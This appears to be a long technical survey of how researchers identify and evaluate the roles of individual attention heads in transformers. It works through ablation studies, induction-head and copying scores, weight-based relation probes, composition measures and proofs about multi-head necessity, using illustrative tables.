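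The three heads reach only two columns to the right, and the model often fails on longer chains such as 445 + 555, where the carry from the units has to pass through two columns that each sum to nine. The model can fail this way even when every head does its own job correctly, so perfect subtask scores don't guarantee that the subtasks together solve the problem.

The test on digit-sum questions also can't show that heads 1 and 2 handle carries. To test that, one has to remove the same heads on questions with carries and compare the results.

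### Multiplication with three heads

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, made this comparison for a one-layer model that multiplies a five-digit number by a single digit. The model writes the answer backwards, starting with the units. They sorted the questions by subtask and replaced each head's output with its average over the whole dataset. The table shows the average loss. (The paper doesn't define its abbreviation for the second subtask, which seems to be using a carry.)

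| Head removed | Product of two digits | Using a carry | Using a carry that causes another carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | **7.846** | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | **6.161** |
| Head 2 | **5.552** | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each head has a large effect on only one subtask, and that subtask is different for each head. This pattern is better evidence than a large effect in a single column, because a head that was important for everything would have large effects in all three columns.

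Some of the other effects are substantial, although Qiu and colleagues call them minor. A loss of 1.258 means the model typically gives the right digit a probability of about 28%, compared with 99.9% before the removal. Some of this damage could occur even if the heads had strictly separate roles. If a head supplies only carries, replacing its output with an average makes it unclear whether there is a carry, which can also raise the loss on questions without one.

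The result for head 2 is harder to explain. Every digit that uses a carry also requires a product, so if head 2 were the only source of products, it should be just as important on carry questions. But removing it on those questions raises the loss to only 1.258. Either the model has another source for products when there is a carry, or head 2's job is narrower than its label.

The number of heads also affects how neatly the work divides. The model gets 83.6% of the answers right with one head, 96.3% with two, and 99.8% with three, and adding more makes almost no difference. According to Qiu and colleagues, several subtasks share a head when there are fewer than three heads, and several heads do the same subtask when there are more than three. They base this on attention maps, but heads that attend to the same digits can write different things to the output, so the maps alone don't show that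 the extra heads are duplicates.

Both studies used three heads because the attention patterns were clearest with that number. The clear division of labour between the heads is therefore partly a result of which model the researchers chose to analyse.

### The same subtasks in different heads

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) examines how much of the division of labor between heads is the same from one model to another. The researchers trained 46 models, mostly with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both, and added examples with long chains of carries. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

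The algorithm they describe labels each column as carry, no carry, or, when the digits add up to nine, uncertain. An uncertain column takes its label from the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the two left columns are uncertain until the 5 + 8 on the right produces a carry, which makes both of them carry too. This method handles the long carry chains that the earlier model got wrong.

All 27 accurate models that do addition, with or without subtraction, performed every subtask the algorithm requires. But the heads that did each subtask, and the number of duplicates, varied between models. A label such as "the carry head" therefore applies only to a particular trained model, while the list of subtasks may apply to all of them.

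Quirke and colleagues also found that the model depended on whole classes of nodes with the same role, but not on any single node. A node here is one head or feed-forward block at one token position. In such a model, removing one head at a time can leave a subtask completely undetected.

Quirke and colleagues therefore tested the nodes they had identified as a group. In a five-digit addition model, they kept 48 of the 152 nodes and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept a random set of 48 nodes. When they replaced the other nodes' outputs with those from other questions, the model retained 62%. In models that do both addition and subtraction, the identified nodes at first retained only 19% to 66% of the accuracy on subtraction. They later traced this gap to parts they had missed.

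### Opposite orders over the same tokens

In the arithmetic models, each head does a part of the calculation that we can name. Sometimes the parts are less obvious, as in a toy model that reads a string containing two letters from A, B and C, possibly the same letter twice, among irrelevant tokens. The model must identify the pair regardless of order, so there are six possible answers.

The model has two heads. Head 1 ranks the letters A, B, C from highest to lowest and puts all of its attention on the highest-ranked letter in the string. Head 2 ranks them C, B, A. If head 1 attends to B, the string can't contain an A, because the head would have attended to the A instead. Its output can therefore raise the logits of BB and BC without raising the logit of AB.

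| Letters | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 supports | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | A | AA, AB, AC | A | AA |
| A, B | A | AA, AB, AC | B | AB, BB |
| A, C | A | AA, AB, AC | C | AC, BC, CC |
| B, B | B | BB, BC | B | AB, BB |
| B, C | B | BB, BC | C | AC, BC, CC |
| C, C | C | CC | C | AC, BC, CC |

In every row, the right answer is the only one that both heads support. If the six pairs are equally common, guessing among the answers that one head supports is right 50% of the time, while choosing the answer that both support is always right.

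Each head performs a subtask perfectly. Head 1 finds the letter that comes first in the alphabet, and head 2 finds the one that comes last. But an evaluator has to guess the right subtask to see this. Someone who tested whether head 1 detects a C would find that it attends to the C in only one of the three pairs with a C.

This task doesn't require the heads to divide the work. A single head that attends equally to all three letters, with values of 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, would produce a different average for each pair: 0 for AA, 0.5 for AB, 1 for BB, 1.5 for AC, 2 for BC and 3 for CC. An output layer with biases can distinguish these six averages.

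Using one head instead of two takes more resources as lists get longer. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, considered lists of $n$ whole numbers, from which one linear classifier has to read off the smallest and another the largest. Two small heads are enough, one for the smallest number and one for the largest. They proved that if a single head has to supply both, and the numbers come from a large enough range, then the number of entries in its value vectors, their precision or the logarithm of their size must grow at least roughly as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

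### Positive and negative heads

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found a division of labour that relies on subtraction. Each prompt contains $L$ examples $(x_l, y_l)$ that follow a linear rule $y = \beta \cdot x$ plus noise, and then a new point $x_q$. The model must predict the $y$ for $x_q$. The rule changes between prompts, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

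After training, the model's prediction has approximately this form:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_h \mu_h \sum_l A_{h,l}\, y_l, \qquad A_{h,l} \propto \exp(\omega_h\, x_l \cdot x_q)$$

$\omega_h$ comes from the QK circuit of head $h$, and $\mu_h$ comes from its OV circuit. In positive heads, both are positive, so the heads attend more to examples that resemble the new point and add the average $y$ of those examples to the prediction. In negative heads, both are negative, so the heads attend more to examples opposite in direction to the new point and subtract their average $y$. The size of $\omega_h$ is nearly the same in all heads, and the $\mu_h$ sum to about zero.

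We can see why this works if $\omega$ is small. The attention weights of a positive head are then approximately

$$A_l \approx \frac{1}{L}\bigl[1 + \omega\,(x_l - \bar{x}) \cdot x_q\bigr]$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $x_l$. A negative head has the same weights with a minus sign in front of $\omega$. When the model subtracts the output of one from the output of the other, the first term cancels, and with it the plain average of the $y_l$. What remains is

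$$\hat{y} \approx 2\mu\omega \cdot \frac{1}{L} \sum_l y_l\,(x_l - \bar{x}) \cdot x_q$$

This is the prediction from one step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from $\beta = 0$, except that $\bar{x}$ is subtracted. He et al. call it debiased gradient descent.

Suppose the rule is $y = 3x$ and the prompt contains two examples, one with $x = 0$ and $y = 0$ and one with $x = 2$ and $y = 6$. Let $\omega$ be 0.1 and $\mu$ be 5.

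| New point | Right answer | Positive head | Negative head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16.5 | −13.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 18.0 | −12.0 | 5.9 |
| −1 | −3 | 13.5 | −16.5 | −3.0 |

On its own, each head is far off, because it contributes half of the signal plus a constant of about 15 or −15. As with heads A and B in the counting example, the two constants have to cancel, but here the cancellation appears regularly in training. He and colleagues also showed that models with several heads make smaller errors than models with one head, which can't cancel the average in this way.

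If there are more than two heads, those with the same sign do similar work, so they may be redundant even though the model needs both signs. Scores for single heads would not show this. A better test would be to remove all the positive heads or all the negative heads, or to change their number while keeping the sum of the $\mu_h$ at zero.

The same model can also learn several regression problems at once, each with its own $y$. He and colleagues found that different heads handle different problems when there are more heads than problems. When there are fewer heads than problems, but more than half as many, individual heads handle several problems at once.

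Every head can serve two problems at once, because the attention weights in the formula depend on the $x_l$ but not on the $y_l$. If both problems use the same $x_l$ in the same way, one positive and one negative head can average both sets of $y_l$, and the cancellation works separately for each set. Each head would then belong to both problems, so we would need to score it on both.

### A task that one head cannot solve

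Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026), in *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One*, proved that some tasks require more than one head. In their Endpoint Selection Problem, the input consists of two items, a selector and a fixed final token:

u v 1 #

The model must output the first item if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2. The possible pairs are the arrows of a directed graph, and "a b" is the arrow from a to b. The model has one attention layer and no feed-forward block, and it answers at the "#" position.

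A model with one head can't solve this task if the graph contains a cycle, meaning that you can follow the arrows from some item back to itself. The simplest cycle has two arrows, so both "a b" and "b a" can occur.

As in the analysis of the counting heads, multiplying the logit of u minus the logit of v by the softmax denominator preserves the sign of the difference and gives a sum with one term for each input token. If only the selector changes, only its term changes. Since the sum must be positive for selector 1 and negative for selector 2, selector 1's term must be greater than selector 2's.

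Let $f(u)$ be the amount by which selector 1 supports item u, minus the amount by which selector 2 supports it. For every pair that can occur, we need

$$f(u) > f(v)$$

If both "a b" and "b a" occur, this requires $f(a) > f(b)$ and $f(b) > f(a)$, which is impossible. A longer cycle leads to the same contradiction. It doesn't matter how many entries the embeddings have or how precise they are, because $f$ always assigns a single number to each item. (This is a shorter version of the proof by Tesfaye and colleagues, who reduce longer cycles step by step to a cycle of two.)

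With two heads, embeddings with only five entries are enough for any graph, as long as their precision grows with the logarithm of the number of items. In a version with larger embeddings, head 1 always gives the most weight to the first item, and head 2 to the second. The selector only changes how much weight that item gets. If the selector is 2, head 2 gives the selector token almost no weight, which leaves more for the other tokens.

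| Selector is 2 | Weight on first item | Weight on second item |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| Head 2 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| Total | 0.687 | 0.751 |

When the selector is 2, the second item wins by a small margin, and when it is 1, the first item does. Head 1 alone always gives the first item as the answer, and head 2 alone always gives the second. The two heads are therefore completely complementary, since head 1 is right whenever the selector is 1 and head 2 is right whenever it is 2, and each is wrong otherwise. If both selectors are equally common, each head is right half of the time.

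When every ordered pair of different items can occur, the best possible model with one head gets 75% of the answers right. Tesfaye and colleagues trained single heads that reached only about 65% to 72%, while two heads got every answer right.

The theorem depends on where the model answers. Hsu and Xu point out that the impossibility disappears if the model can answer at the selector's position. The query then depends on the selector, so a single head can attend to the first or the second item as required. The theorem also depends on having only a linear output layer after the head. A sufficiently large neural network after a single head can compute essentially any function, given enough dimensions or precision. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the arithmetic models, which have feed-forward blocks, need three heads.

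Hsu and Xu also discuss a simpler case, computing the XOR of two bits, which they credit to Viswanathan. XOR is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. For any single head, the outputs for 01 and 10 lie on the line between the outputs for 00 and 11, so a linear classifier can't separate 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. Two heads can solve the task if one computes OR (at least one bit is 1) and the other computes AND (both are 1), because XOR is OR minus AND.

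If each head's output is taken as the answer to XOR, the OR head is right in three of the four cases and the AND head is right only for 00. The AND head's accuracy of 25% is worse than guessing, but without that head the model would get 11 wrong.

### How heads come to have different jobs

Training doesn't always produce specialised heads, even where they would help. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* studies when they appear during training, and Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, ask how much data specialisation requires. Both use a simplified task. Each input is a sequence of tokens, and each token is a list of $D$ random numbers. One token also contains a hidden signal, and the model must output that token. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions, called features.

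Each head $h$ has a learned vector $k_h$ and attends more to tokens that point in a similar direction. The alignment between head $h$ and feature $f$ is

$$m_{hf} = \frac{k_h \cdot k_f^*}{D}$$

where $k_f^*$ is the direction of the feature. (The earlier work scales the vectors differently.) The heads are specialised if they have different alignments with the features.

In one version, there are two features. The first always has the same sign, but the sign of the second varies at random between inputs. A head aligned with the positive version of the second feature is less likely to attend to the right token when that feature is negative. Two heads can do better if each aligns with a different sign.

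**Training time.** All heads first align with the constant feature, and only later do they split. In a simulation with $D$ = 10,000, the first step took about one unit of training time and the split came after about ten. (Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.) The split takes longer because the average of the second feature is zero, so at first nothing pushes the heads towards either sign. They have only a tiny accidental alignment with it from their random starting weights, of a size around $\eta/\sqrt{D}$, where $\eta$ is the scale of those weights. This alignment grows exponentially at some rate $C$, so it becomes noticeable after a time of about

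$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{C} \log \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}$$

If $\eta$ is 1, increasing $D$ from 10,000 to 100 million doubles the waiting time.

If the features vary independently and have different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first. With three features and eight heads, each head settles on one of the eight combinations of plus and minus signs, not on a single feature. A score based on one feature per head would rate them all as impure, although together they cover every combination. On any input, most heads don't match the signal and add noise. In this model, ordinary softmax can't switch them off, because each head's weights must add up to 1 and the model averages all the heads equally.

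Whether heads specialise can depend on the amount of training data. Catteau and colleagues fixed the number of training inputs $N$ and looked for the weights that minimise the training loss plus a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The result depends on the ratio $N/D$. In the version with the flipping sign, the two heads are identical below a certain ratio and specialised above it. If the features have different strengths, each has its own threshold, which is higher for weaker features. They also trained small versions of BERT on datasets of different sizes and found that heads that track grammatical relations appear over a fairly narrow range of sizes.

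When the penalty is large, the critical ratio for the first feature is about $\lambda/C$, where $C$ also determines the waiting time. A feature that takes longer to learn therefore also requires more data. The calculation uses a method from statistical physics. Catteau and colleagues don't prove that the method's assumptions hold for this model, but their simulations agree with the calculation.

When the penalty is small, there is another phase between identical and specialised heads. Finding it requires measuring both the distance between the heads, $\lVert k_1 - k_2 \rVert^2 / 2D$, and their alignment with the flipping feature.

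| Phase | Distance between the heads | Alignment with the flipping feature |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | zero | zero for both |
| Different but not specialised | above zero | zero for both |
| Specialised | above zero | opposite signs |

In the middle phase, the heads have different weights and attend differently, but only because of accidental patterns in the training inputs. Neither head has learned anything about the sign of the second feature. Someone who compared only the heads' attention patterns might conclude that they had divided the work. The alignment $m_{hf}$ shows that they haven't, but one can calculate it only because the researchers put the features into the data.

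## Can a head be judged by where it attends or by its weights?

In most trained models, nobody knows in advance what the heads should have learned. Researchers can still look at which tokens a head attends to, or multiply its weight matrices to see what it would write if it attended to a given token. Both methods take little compute because they don't require a separate run of the model for every head, but they don't show whether the model uses what the head writes.

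### Does the head attend to the right word?

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used an early score of this kind to examine BERT's heads in *What Does BERT Look At?* They took sentences with annotated grammar and checked how often each head attends most to the grammatically related word. One head linked direct objects to their verbs about 87% of the time, but no head did well on all grammatical relations together.

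This score counts only which word gets the highest weight, so a head that gives the right word 0.21 and the runner-up 0.20 gets the same credit as a head that gives the right word 0.99. Word order can also inflate the score. An English article usually comes just before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next word would appear to track the relation between them. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

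### Induction heads and prefix matching

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If the text contains "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head attends to "sat", the word that followed "cat" last time, and raises the logit for "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information about each token to the token after it. The induction head can then attend to tokens that came after an earlier copy of the current one. Because the mechanism needs two layers, a one-layer model such as the counting model can't have an induction head.

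The usual test uses random tokens, so that a head can't do well just by attending to words that often follow the current one. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, generated 50 random tokens and repeated them four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average weight that a token gives to the tokens that directly followed it in earlier copies. For a sequence of $n$ different tokens that occurs only twice, this is

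$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

In the sequence A B C A B C, $n$ is 3. The second A should attend to the first B, the second B to the first C, and the second C to the second A. The weights of the induction head in this table are invented.

| Token in the second copy | Token it should attend to | Induction head | Equal attention to all tokens so far | Previous-token head |
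|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (position 4) | B (position 2) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B (position 5) | C (position 3) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C (position 6) | A (position 4) | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 |

The head with equal attention scores 0.21 only because the sequence is short. On a sequence of 200 tokens, like those of Crosbie and Shutova, it would score less than 0.02. The previous-token head scores zero even though the induction head depends on it, so a low score doesn't mean a head is useless for induction.

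About 30 of the 1,024 heads in the language model Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98. To test whether these heads matter, Crosbie and Shutova gave the model ten labelled letter sequences and asked it to label a new one. In one task, the sequences either repeated two letters, like X H X H, or were random. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring 3% of heads with averages. In a second test, they left these heads in place and only stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones.

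| Change to the model | Repeated letters | Pairs of words (first set) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| Top 3% of heads removed | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Only their induction attention blocked | 58.7% | 82.2% |
| Random heads from the same layers removed | 79.7% | 98.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. In the letter task, blocking the induction attention does about 80% as much damage as removing the heads. In the word task, where the model has to recognise pairs such as a fruit followed by an animal, it does only a little over half as much. The high-scoring heads therefore probably do something else as well, at least for words. Blocking may even overstate the role of the induction pattern, because attention weights must sum to 1 and moving the blocked weight to other tokens could itself do damage.

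In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports testing how well the simple description fits the heads of two-layer models. He replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the loss from ablating each head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and including matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore came from attention that the description leaves out.

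Researchers also use the prefix-matching score to follow heads during training. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, identified the training samples that most influenced induction heads in four language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The score rose later when they removed influential samples, up to 10% of the total, and earlier when they repeated them. Removing or repeating random samples had no such effect. The models' ability to learn from their context changed along with the score. This is consistent with induction heads supporting that ability, but many of the influential samples were repetitive code or markup, which could also have taught other parts of the model to use context.

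The score depends somewhat on the kind of token. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, which processes both text and speech, on random sequences of text tokens, speech tokens, and a mixture of the two. Similar heads had relatively high scores in each case, but the scores themselves varied.

### Selectivity

The same attention weight can mean different things in different texts. A weight of 0.1 is ordinary if there are only ten tokens, but a hundred times the average if there are 1,000. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, therefore compares a head's attention to its target with equal attention:

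$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ is the number of target positions. Xu calculates each head's selectivity for six kinds of target, including the previous token, the first token, and the token an induction head should attend to. Xu then assigns each head to the kind for which its selectivity is highest, if that selectivity is at least 30.

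Xu's induction test uses sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B occurs once and A appears again at the end. The only target is B, so a selectivity of 30 requires a weight of 30/255, or about 0.12. A head can therefore count as an induction head while giving 88% of its attention to other tokens. In the six-token example above, even a perfect induction head can't score more than 5, so selectivities are comparable only between contexts of similar length.

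Xu must have calculated something slightly different from the printed formula. Attention to the target is at most 1, so the formula can't give a selectivity above $T-k$, which is 255 here, but Xu reports values of a million to ten million for some previous-token heads. Dividing by the average weight the head gives to the other positions would explain such values, because this average can be almost zero. With that definition, a selectivity of 30 requires a weight of 0.105, almost the same as with the printed formula. A selectivity of 100, the threshold Xu uses to select previous-token heads for ablation, would require a weight of 0.28 instead of 0.39.

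A threshold much lower than 30-fold would be enough to rule out chance. When Xu measured attention to random positions, a selectivity of 2 was above the 99th percentile in every model tested. Labelling heads by their highest selectivity can also hide induction heads in larger models, where at least 70% of the heads attend most selectively to the first token. A head with a selectivity of 60 for induction and 100 for the first token would count only as a first-token head. To find induction heads, Xu therefore ignores these labels and selects every head whose induction selectivity is at least 50.

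Xu chose this second threshold because ablating every head above it reduced one model's induction accuracy to zero. In three larger models, the heads above the threshold accounted for 94% to 100% of the effect. But before the ablation, those models got only 1.0% to 4.8% of the synthetic sequences right. The lowest figure is 20 right answers out of 2,000, which is little to calibrate a threshold on.

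### What would the head write?

An attention pattern doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues found that models with more than 16 layers have a few heads that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores. Given A B … A, such a head attends to B but makes B less likely, so it would look like a good induction head if judged only by its attention. Crosbie and Shutova still use only prefix matching, because they argue that high copying scores are common among less relevant heads. They call the prefix-matching score a proxy and note that identifying a true induction head requires examining its mechanism.

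The OV circuit, written as a table of tokens by tokens, shows what a head would write:

$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$$

$E$ contains the embeddings, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $U$ converts the result into logits. Row $s$ of $E W_{OV} U$ shows how attending to token $s$ changes each token's logit. In a copying head, the diagonal entries should be large and positive.

A common summary uses the eigenvalues of $M$. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ belongs to a combination of tokens that the table turns into $\lambda$ times the same combination, so a positive $\lambda$ means that the combination reinforces itself. The copying score is

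$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The eigenvalue score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses such a score alongside one for prefix matching, and an ideal induction head gets 1 on both. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that the eigenvalue score agrees well with the copying they measured on random tokens.

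But a head can get a perfect copying score without copying every token. Here is an invented table for two tokens:

| Token attended to | Change in logit of A | Change in logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | −3 | +4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1. But the head favours B whichever token it attends to, and attending to A makes A less likely. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so one strongly copied token can hide another that the head suppresses. Checking each diagonal entry separately would reveal the suppressed token.

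The copying score would be meaningless for the counting model. The model's answers are "4" and "5", which never occur among the digits the head reads, so whether a 0 raises the logit of "0" is irrelevant to counting.

### Inferring relations between tokens

Copying is only one thing a head can do with a token. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a method called MAPS that also looks for other relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. It uses the same table $M$ and a list $D_R$ of token pairs for each relation $R$:

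$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\bigl[t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\bigr]$$

$M_s$ is the row for token $s$, and the term in the sum is 1 if $t$ is among the $k$ tokens whose logits increase most, and 0 otherwise. So $\phi_R$ is the share of pairs for which the head promotes the right partner. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. Applying the same formula to $-M_s$ finds heads that suppress the partner.

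Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if $\phi_R$ is at least 15%. This is far above chance, since ten tokens are 0.02% of a vocabulary of 50,000. But a "country-to-capital" head that meets this threshold may still fail to promote the capital for 85% of the countries on the list.

The table simplifies the rest of the model in two ways. It feeds the head a plain token embedding, although earlier layers have usually changed the representation before it reaches the head. It also converts the head's output directly into logits, ignoring later layers. Elhelo and Geva tested the first simplification in Llama-3.1 8B with prompts such as "This is a document about England". They projected each head's actual output onto the vocabulary and checked whether "London" was among the top tokens. For capitals, the correlation between this score and $\phi_R$ across heads was 0.85. For the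 relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word, and 0.36 when the head could attend to the whole prompt.

They also set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero. The table shows accuracy on prompts that require the relation and, as a control, on other tasks.

| Relation | Full model | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
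|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% and 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% and 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% and 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% and 88% |

The heads for capitals look specific to their relation, while those for comparatives clearly matter for other tasks too. However, these results are for groups that can contain 150 heads or more, so they show that the ranking finds important heads, but not that every head with a high score is important.

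The test also covers only relations already on the list. To find others, Elhelo and Geva selected the tokens whose embeddings the head enlarges most, measured by $\lVert e_s W_{OV} \rVert / \lVert e_s \rVert$, looked at what the head promotes for each, and had GPT-4o describe the patterns. This produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One description was of a head that extends time periods, from "day" to "month" and from "month" to "year".

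We can apply the MAPS formula to the noisy majority task by using the pairs 1 → "4" and 0 → "5", with only the logits of "4" and "5" in the table and $k = 1$. The invented counting head gets a perfect score. Another head might add 0.5 to $z_4 - z_5$ for a 0 and 1.5 for a 1. It raises "4" relative to "5" for both digits, so it gets only the first pair right and scores 50%. But if it attends equally to every 0 and 1 and ignores everything else, its contribution is above 1 exactly when the 1s are in the majority. The rest of the model can then subtract 1 to give $z_4 - z_5$ the correct sign.

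A perfect score can be just as misleading. The counting heads that failed had usable value vectors but attended badly, and a score based only on the OV circuit can't detect that cause of failure.

### Do two heads work together?

Weights can also show whether a later head is able to read what an earlier head writes. The composition score comes from the same 2021 work that named the QK and OV circuits:

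$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert W' W \rVert_F}{\lVert W' \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $W'$ is the later head's QK matrix if we are measuring the earlier head's effect on where the later head attends, or the later head's OV matrix if we are measuring the effect on what it moves. $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head does not read.

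Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strong directions can dominate this score. Their alternative ignores strength. It takes the set of directions in which the earlier head can write and the set the later head can read, and measures the overlap:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

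Here $m$ is the number of dimensions of a head. The angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between a direction in one set and a direction in the other, $\theta_2$ is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The projection kernel is $m$ if the two sets coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose an earlier head writes in direction 1 with strength 10 and in direction 2 with strength 1. Compare two later heads:

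| The later head reads | Composition score | Projection kernel (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 with strength 10, direction 3 with strength 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Direction 1 with strength 1, direction 2 with strength 10 | 0.14 | 2 |

The composition score ranks the first pair higher, and the projection kernel ranks the second pair higher. Which measure is better depends on whether the strengths matter. If direction 2 carries only noise, it should get little weight, as it does in the composition score. If it carries a weak but useful signal, the projection kernel is better at finding the connection.

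In a two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the projection kernel was high only between the two main previous-token heads and the strongest induction head, as expected. The composition score was high for only one of these two pairs, and was relatively high for many unrelated pairs. In GPT-2 small, each head uses a 64-dimensional subspace of the model's 768 dimensions, so the projection kernel between two random subspaces of that size would average $64^2/768$, or about 5.3 out of a maximum of 64.

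Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two scores agree well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among the pairs in the top 3% of either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from the selection, since many pairs were included for being high on one score and were lower on the other. Still, the two scores can produce quite different lists of the most closely connected heads.

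Neither score depends on the input. Even if a later head can read everything an earlier head writes, the two don't interact on a text where the later head attends to other positions.

### Concentrated attention and half a bracket matcher

Two first-layer heads in TabPFN, a model for tables, are equally selective but not equally important. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* measures selectivity by normalised entropy, which is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if it is spread equally. On one of the two datasets, where the target is $a \cdot b + c$, heads 0 and 2 both have an entropy of 0.22. Ablating head 2 changes the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as ablating any head in any other layer, while ablating head 0 has almost no effect.

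Entropy measures how concentrated the attention is, but not which position gets it. This dataset has only four positions to attend to, and if the entropy is divided by the logarithm of 4, a value of 0.22 corresponds to a head that gives about 94% of its attention to one position and spreads the rest equally. The entropies don't distinguish between three possible explanations: heads 0 and 2 attend to different columns of the table, they attend to the same column but write different things, or other heads replace head 0 when it is missing.

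A 2026 analysis of a small character-level transformer trained on texts by Nietzsche found a head whose weights are more promising than its attention. Its copying score is 0.615, compared with at most 0.35 for the model's other 23 heads. Attending to an opening bracket makes the head raise the logit of the closing bracket, and attending to a closing bracket makes it lower that logit. Someone who looked only at the OV circuit might conclude that the head closes brackets.

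Its attention doesn't fit this role. The head often attends to brackets, but it doesn't distinguish between those that are still open and those that are already closed. Take this text:

A (B (C) D

The first opening bracket still needs to be closed, but the head attends slightly more to the second, which is already closed. It tends to follow the most recent bracket. This rule would work if brackets were never nested, because an opening bracket would always need a closing one and a closing bracket would mean that nothing is open. After the "(C)" in this example, however, the rule would make the needed closing bracket less likely. The evidence comes from a handful of hand-written texts, on which the head mostly behaved like an induction head.

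### Many attention patterns for the same brackets

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a model can match brackets without a head that attends to the most recent unclosed bracket, although such a head is the natural one to look for when seeking a better bracket matcher. They studied strings of correctly nested brackets of several types, with a limit on nesting depth. The model has to know which type of bracket may be closed next.

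A simple construction shows how this is possible. Suppose an earlier layer has already worked out the depth of each bracket, with both brackets of a pair at the same depth. The head's output has one entry for each combination of type and depth. An opening bracket adds to its entry and a closing bracket subtracts from the same entry, so a closed pair cancels. Here are two heads that do this for the string `( [ ] {`:

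| Bracket | Entry | Head with equal attention (weight × value) | Head with unequal attention (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | round, depth 1 | 1/4 × 1 | 1/6 × 1 |
| [ | square, depth 2 | 1/4 × 1 | 1/6 × 1 |
| ] | square, depth 2 | 1/4 × (−1) | 1/2 × (−1/3) |
| { | curly, depth 2 | 1/4 × 1 | 1/6 × 1 |

In both heads, the square brackets cancel, and the round and curly ones remain. A feed-forward block can then pick the deepest remaining entry, which is the curly bracket. The first head attends equally to everything, while the second gives half of its attention to a bracket that no longer matters. Both heads provide the information needed to close the curly bracket, even though neither picks it out by attention. Almost any other way of distributing attention by type and depth also lets the pairs cancel, given suitable values. The remaining entries get smaller as the string gets longer,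 so the feed-forward block needs more precision.

Wen and colleagues proved that models that solve the task must satisfy a balance condition of this sort, but that the condition is loose enough for a layer's attention pattern to be almost random without affecting what the model does. In their experiments, ordinary training also led to very different solutions, even when they severely restricted the architecture.

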